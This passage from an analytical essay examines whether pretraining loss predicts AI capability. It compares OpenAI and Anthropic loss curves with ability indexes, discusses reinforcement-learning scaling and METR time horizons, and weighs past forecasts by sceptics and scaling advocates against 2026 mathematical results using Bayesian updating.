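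杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of prediction loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written reasoning well. Below 0.8, models became far better at hacking and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-open mathematical problems. As loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, and nobody has tests for them yet.

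Pachocki matched abilities to levels after the models existed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. So Pachocki and his critics agree more than they seem to. He expects lower loss to bring new abilities but cannot say which, while Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to be confident that new abilities will come.

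The lowest possible loss on this code is also unknown, and Pachocki thinks small reductions near that minimum may bring large gains. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is 18% of the gap between Astra's loss and the minimum if the minimum is 0.6, and 48% if it is 0.7.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the values on both companies' charts. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June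 2024. It was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. An internal model reached 0.225 in November.

Anthropic's loss figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict better. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone can make a difference of this size, since a loss of 0.9 nats per token equals 0.225 nats per character if the average token has four characters. The data also affects the loss. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 was measured on web text, and code is much easier to predict than prose because it follows strict rules.

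The curve's shape can mislead even when all the models come from one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code even if they were no better at anything else.

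### Falling loss without much more computation

Both curves steepen in 2026, but this is weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis than it might appear. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have become the main source of progress, so the total computation used in training is now a poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss.

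gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation of the same kind for OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. That would make the sudden drop a one-time catch-up, and the rate of 2026 would be a poor guide to later years.

Better data can also reduce the computation a model needs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of publicly known methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by their losses on a fixed text, which would have been unfair because the models had trained on different data. They estimated that newer text cut the computation needed to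 reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, while newer methods alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of McCandlish's figure, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The values below, from 机器之心, use Anthropic's own version of the index, for which Anthropic tests its own models at their best internal settings but OpenAI's models at public settings.

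| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own scale) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| *Anthropic* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
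| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of RL to reason at length before answering, which it had not done with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 because it is larger, but it scores 12 points lower on the index because OpenAI did not train it to reason this way. Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss would block GPT-4.5 but allow o3.

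Epoch AI's own data contains a cleaner comparison, between three models that had the same pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. V3 scored 133.1, R1 scored 139.7, and an updated R1 released four months later scored 142.0.

Loss can also fail to track ability for less interesting reasons. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be very capable. Kaplan lists more realistic cases, such as changing the final phase of training or adding a second training objective, which can worsen the pretraining loss without harming the finished model.

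Ivanov also estimated how much ability rises when the loss does not change. The estimate uses 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' training data, adjusted it for differences in tokens, and fitted

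ability index = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in the index. The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0), so a model released a year later scored about 7 points higher even if its base model predicted text equally well. This rate is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained over the same period. The results were nearly the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which counts against Ord's worry about code, at least for open models.

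About half of the progress would then continue if pretraining loss stopped falling. But the date stands in for everything that improved over time and is not reflected in the loss, including RL, longer reasoning, better example conversations and perhaps changes to the pretraining data that improve test results but not the prediction of average text. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models. Developers might also change how much they invest in later training if the loss stopped falling.

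### Two trend breaks that do not match

OpenAI's prediction loss and its models' ability have not moved together. Mowshowitz notes that the loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.3. The loss then began to fall seven times as fast, but from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the index rose at about 13 points a year. That is close to the rate Epoch AI finds for the best reasoning models since 2024, which is 14 points a year, compared with 6 before reasoning models.

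According to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain how a model can be a much better predictor without its index score rising to match. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

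The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company's index scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both changes. Some observers instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, the largest changes in the trend of ability since 2023 came from a stage of training that prediction loss does not measure.

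The usual loss doesn't capture longer reasoning because it measures a model's predictions at each position after a single pass through its layers, with no chance to write out steps first. Writing out steps can let a model solve problems that its fixed number of layers can't solve in one pass, and Pachocki concedes that it raises performance without lowering perplexity. But OpenAI found that models with lower loss could do more tasks without any written reasoning, so pretraining seems to remove the need for written steps on some problems.

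### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

If half or more of the gains come from outside pretraining, it matters whether those gains will run out. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) examines this, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students. In one, accuracy rises with the computation used for RL, and in the other it rises with the computation used for answering, which depends mostly on how long the model reasons.

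Each tenfold increase in computation for answering adds about the same number of percentage points, while a tenfold increase in computation for RL adds only half as many. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation for answering, or about 10,000 times as much for RL. In general, matching the gain from reasoning *x* times as long takes *x*² times as much RL, so ten times as much RL gives about the same gain as reasoning three times as long.

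Ord argued that RL had nevertheless looked cheap because developers started with very little of it. Ten times as much RL adds 9% to the total cost of training if RL was 1% of that cost, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL was half. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL by a factor of about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that they could not do so again. Longer reasoning instead adds to the cost of every answer. A model that writes 100 times as many tokens costs roughly 100 times as much to use.

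The estimate depends on one model's results on one kind of problem, and better RL methods could make the line steeper. The index has kept rising in a straight line since Ord wrote, which is consistent with his argument. If each tenfold increase in computation brings the same gain, the index will rise in a straight line for as long as developers multiply their computation by the same factor every year. Like James Fodor's argument about the cost of pretraining, Ord's argument is about a practical limit, and it would hold whether or not vectors can represent meaning.

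### Does later training draw out ability or add it?

Researchers explain the gains from later training in two ways. Pachocki and Raschka think that it mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. In Raschka's version, later training gives the model access to the knowledge it gained in pretraining, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to tasks. The other view is that later training adds abilities that a model could not get from predicting text. A model trained to predict text learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes, whereas RL rewards correct answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person from only the rules and its own games, so rewards can create ability without any text to learn from.

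If later training only brings out existing abilities, vectors learned from word patterns already held what reasoning needs, and the second step of the critics' argument is wrong. If later training adds something, the critics are right that better prediction alone was not enough. But RL adjusts a model's parameters without changing its width. If o3 was built on GPT-4o's base model, as their nearly equal losses suggest, it reasons with vectors of the same length. The second reading would then support the critics' claim about next-word prediction but not their claim about vectors.

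Some evidence favours the first reading. The largest PaLM model, which had only been pretrained, did much better on negated questions when its solved example included the reasoning. No parameter changed, so the ability must have been there already. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues let models from before and after RL try each problem many times. The models with RL were better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. The same year, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues added vectors to base models' hidden states at about 12% of the tokens to prompt steps such as checking a result. This closed up to 91% of the gap to reasoning models on sets of mathematics problems, without changing any parameters.

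Other results suggest the opposite. In ProRL (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model with RL for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed on however many times it tried.

Counting attempts needs some care, because a model can be right by luck. Answers in the competition that OpenAI used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Long proofs that a computer can check avoid this problem, because random guessing is very unlikely to produce a valid one.

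The number of attempts a base model needs to solve a problem also makes the choice between the two readings a matter of degree. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, picking out the successful one takes about 10 bits of information, and it seems fair to say that RL drew the ability out. If it would succeed once in 10¹² attempts, the selection takes about 40 bits, and it is a stretch to call the ability "already present". RL also cannot start with such a problem, because the model would in practice never succeed and so never get a reward. But RL can reach it in stages, by first training the model on problems it sometimes solves and then on harder ones that use the same skills. So both readings could be true of the same model, the first for the early part of RL and the second for the later part.

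To test whether RL adds reasoning ability or only draws out what the base model already has, an experiment could take several base models with different losses and give them all increasing amounts of the same RL until their scores stop rising. If RL only draws ability out, each model's score should level off at a point that depends on its base model, and the base model should be able to reach the same score with a feasible number of attempts. If RL adds ability, scores should keep rising past anything the base model produces. The problems would have to be newer than the training text, with answers too long to guess. An invented game or formal language that appears in no text would also help, because a model that became good at it could not have learned it from people's writing, although it might still be using general skills it already had.

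Researchers could also get evidence by looking inside the models. If they find the vectors that a reasoning model uses to track a problem, they can check whether its base model already computes those vectors and uses them in the same way, as Venhoff and colleagues did for a few kinds of reasoning step. Outsiders can do all this with open models such as DeepSeek's. For the strongest models, only the companies that built them have the base versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves without scores for the base models.

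## How have forecasts based on the claim fared?

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, even without access to the companies' private base models. If vectors cannot support reasoning, people who believed this should have been able to predict what language models would keep failing to do. Several critics made such predictions between 2021 and 2025, and advocates of scaling made their own, but few from either side had a deadline.

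### What the critics predicted

In July 2021 nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that future models would automate routine writing but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would stay weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". nostalgebraist granted that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, and that more data and computation might lower the loss all the way to the entropy of text. The doubt was about the speed of improvement, not about vectors, because the abilities that matter might lie in so small a range of loss that no affordable increase in size would reach them. When the essay appeared that November, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it, and added that a new collection of tests had shown sudden jumps in ability at around 100 billion parameters.

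In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Gary Marcus wrote that scaling laws measure word prediction, not comprehension, and that models might already be close to diminishing returns, though he gave no deadline. One of his examples was a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He did not object to vectors themselves, and remarked that an embedding may be a kind of symbol, but he thought networks lacked operations like those of algebra, which work on a variable whatever its value.

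Marcus (2025) gave a more specific restatement in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He expected longer reasoning to help with mathematics and code, where developers can generate large amounts of checked data, but probably not with open-ended everyday problems. He also expected invented facts and absurd errors to persist, and said investors should expect "a major correction, possibly soon".

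In a 2023 essay, James Fodor expected training costs to reach tens of billions of dollars within about five years, when even the largest companies and governments would have to stop building bigger models. He expected other improvements to continue, but thought that progress would almost certainly slow a lot and that models would not exceed people at a wide range of tasks within five or ten years. In spring 2025 he replied to Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who had argued that AI could soon speed up research enormously. Fodor pointed to a set of new mathematics problems on which the best model scored 25% and all others scored below 5%. He knew of no case in which language models had greatly accelerated science, though he allowed that this might change within a few years.

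The most confident forecast came in November 2025, when *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000. Its author asked why billions of uses of language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scholarly field, and doubted that a million times more data and computation would produce one.

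### What the advocates predicted

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) forecast a loss of 1.24 nats per token for a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3. The forecast used a formula fitted to the GPT-3 family, which gave GPT-3 a loss of 1.73. Nobody can check the forecast, because OpenAI has not published its later models' loss on the same text. Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but that compares a figure in bits with one in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter, nearly as much as the 28% that Branwen forecast for the next step.

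When asked what a model with that lower loss could do, Branwen answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody who did. One guess was that models would master WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about seven points below human accuracy on the test, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count.

Branwen was more accurate about method. In the essay, Branwen asked whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on video and images as well as text, as the core of an RL agent that practises thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 Branwen added the note "Roughly, yes." This forecast was about combining scale with RL, so its success does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

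In a reply posted on their behalf under Fodor's 2025 essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse conceded that nobody could simply assume scaling trends would last, that GPT-4.5 had been disappointing, and that AI surpassing people at nearly every mental skill looked unlikely by 2030. They added that future gains might come from something other than pretraining, such as longer reasoning. Later gains did, although OpenAI's o1 had already shown this was possible before the reply. They also explained why good test scores might change little in practice. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster, the researcher's output rises by at most 25%, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before.

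Some advocates' forecasts were badly wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, but few people would say that happened.

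### Old conjectures, new proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The best efficient method known for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and would reject a fluent argument containing a mistake, accepted the proof.

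VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also includes the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the results AI has helped prove.

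The forum post's author had asked for one correct and novel idea, and language models produced hundreds in less than a year. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also does more than rearrange familiar parts. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the codes that specialists had relied on. nostalgebraist's prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning also failed, at least for models with later training. Fodor's figure of 25% was accurate when he cited it but a poor guide to what models could do about 18 months later.

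These results are strong evidence against the claim that vectors cannot support reasoning. A language model computes with vectors, and a proof of this kind requires it to keep track of many objects, of conditions that hold for every case or only for some, and of assumptions that apply in only part of the argument. If the models do this with a symbol system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would say, then vectors can implement a symbol system.

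The proofs are much weaker evidence about grounding, and a critic can still argue that a model does not know what a coconut is. But it is now hard to claim that all difficult reasoning depends on that kind of knowledge.

The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no ability outside mathematics. He reasonably complained that OpenAI had not described the model's architecture, its training or how often it failed, or said whether it wrote each proof in one go or worked back and forth with Lean. These complaints also suggest a defence of his older position, because Lean is a symbolic system, and a neural network that works with it is arguably a hybrid of the kind he called for in 2022.

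However, Lean cannot account for most of these systems' success, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it leads toward the theorem. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with ten valid moves available at each and only one that leads to the theorem. Lean would accept every move in all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the network has to choose the useful moves.

A checker may have mattered more during training, since it can automatically reward a model for every valid proof. If so, the results came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and a proof checker together, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. VentureBeat reports that researchers also still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. The mathematical results therefore do not show that a bigger pretrained model would have found these proofs by itself.

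### Tasks that take a person days

METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a new and harder set of tasks.

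Fodor expected progress to slow as models became too expensive to enlarge, but on Epoch AI's index the best models have since improved faster than before. His reasoning may still be half right, because recent models have relied less on size than on better algorithms, data and RL. Fodor foresaw that progress would have to come from such methods, but he did not think they could keep up the pace.

Forecasts by people who expected rapid progress were not always accurate either. Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, the first guess looks much more accurate than the second,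 though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall from tenfold a year towards the threefold rate seen before 2024, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR (2026) estimated in January for growth since 2024, so growth may have slowed slightly. It is still close to tenfold a year, and the forecast has another year to run.

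Treating these horizons as a measure of ordinary work leads to the opposite error, overestimating the length of tasks that models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own use of AI, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate from the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 110 times as long as either company's horizon.

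### Where the critics were right, or may still be

The critics' predictions have held up best on reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. The same models can be superhuman at proving theorems and still not be good enough to write a research report unsupervised.

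A 50% horizon can also make a model seem closer to reliable than it is. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. Real failures are not that regular, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result.

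Marcus's 2025 distinction between checkable and open-ended problems has held up fairly well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. The market correction Marcus predicted has not come, and Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently had a blockbuster stock market launch.

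Marcus's 2022 essay can be read in more than one way. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he had argued scaling would not lead to AGI. Read that way, his prediction has not failed, because developers added a great deal besides scale and there is no agreement that the result is AGI. His suggestion that models were close to diminishing returns in 2022 was wrong on any reading, given how much they have improved since.

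The argument about data efficiency remains mostly untested. The forum post's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years after learning from human games. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so the program needed over 2,500 times as much. The proofs don't test the argument, because OpenAI has not said how much practice its model needed. A direct test would give people and models the same few hours with a game nobody had played before and compare how quickly they improved.

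Cost is another open question. The post cites Toby Ord's estimate that increasing RL by the same factor as developers already have would take five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. That would be a serious obstacle if progress depended on RL alone. So far developers have also found cheaper improvements, but these may run out. Fodor's five-year forecast about training costs runs until 2028.

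None of these weaknesses is specific to vectors, since a system of explicit symbols could have them too.

### How far should the evidence move a forecaster?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even Clay Millennium Problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. He complains that people now respond to each success by naming something else AI hasn't done. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down in advance the test and how likely each result would be if the argument were right and if it were wrong.

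Suppose that in early 2023 a forecaster gave a 50% probability to the claim that no system that represents text by learned vectors can solve hard problems by reasoning, whatever its size or later training. The test is whether, by the end of 2026, such a system proves a famous conjecture using a method that specialists consider new, in a proof that a proof checker accepts.

If the claim is true, this result should be very unlikely, say 2%. It should not be zero, since people might supply the main idea or a lucky search might succeed. If the claim is false, the result is still far from certain, because developers might lack the money or the right training methods by 2026, so the forecaster might say 30%. These numbers are judgements, and another forecaster could choose different ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after a proof appears:

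0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.01 / 0.16 ≈ 6%.

If no such proof had appeared, the calculation would have been

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.49 / 0.84 ≈ 58%.

So a failure would have raised the probability by only 8 points, while a success lowers it by 44. This difference is reasonable because almost everyone, including people who rejected the claim, expected models to fail at famous conjectures for a while. Years of such failures therefore gave only weak support to an argument about representation, though they looked like confirmation at the time.

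The answer depends on the starting point and on how strictly the claim rules out the result. This table keeps the 30% fixed and varies the other two numbers.

| Probability of the claim in 2023 | Chance of a proof if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 2% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% | 75% |

A critic in the last row could remain fairly confident in the claim, but only by holding that a vector-based model unable to reason had a one-in-ten chance of proving a famous conjecture. Raising that chance after the fact makes the claim less predictive.

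A forecaster should not apply the same factor of 15 for each of OpenAI's 372 results. If the first proof had some explanation compatible with the claim, such as an unusually effective search with Lean, it would make the others likely too. Evidence of a different kind is more informative. Hong's finding that models fall short at office work slightly favours the claim. If that finding had a probability of 95% under the claim and 70% otherwise, it would raise the claim's probability from 6% to about 8%.

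The same proofs should hardly change a forecaster's view of a narrower claim, that pretraining alone will never produce reasoning at any affordable scale. If that claim is true, the probability of a proof by 2026 might be 25%, because RL and proof checkers could still lead to one. If it is false, pretraining alone is another possible route, and the probability might be 35%. A forecaster who gave the claim a 50% chance before the proofs would then give it about 42%.

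To learn more about pretraining, the forecaster needs a test without the other ingredients. For example, a developer could train a much larger base model, give it no RL or tools, and see whether it solves hard problems written after its training. If success had a probability of 5% under the narrower claim and 40% otherwise, a success would lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 11%. Alternatively, base models might keep getting larger and their loss might keep falling, but they might solve no more of these problems, even with many attempts at each. If that result had a probability of 50% under the claim and 10% otherwise, it would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 83%.
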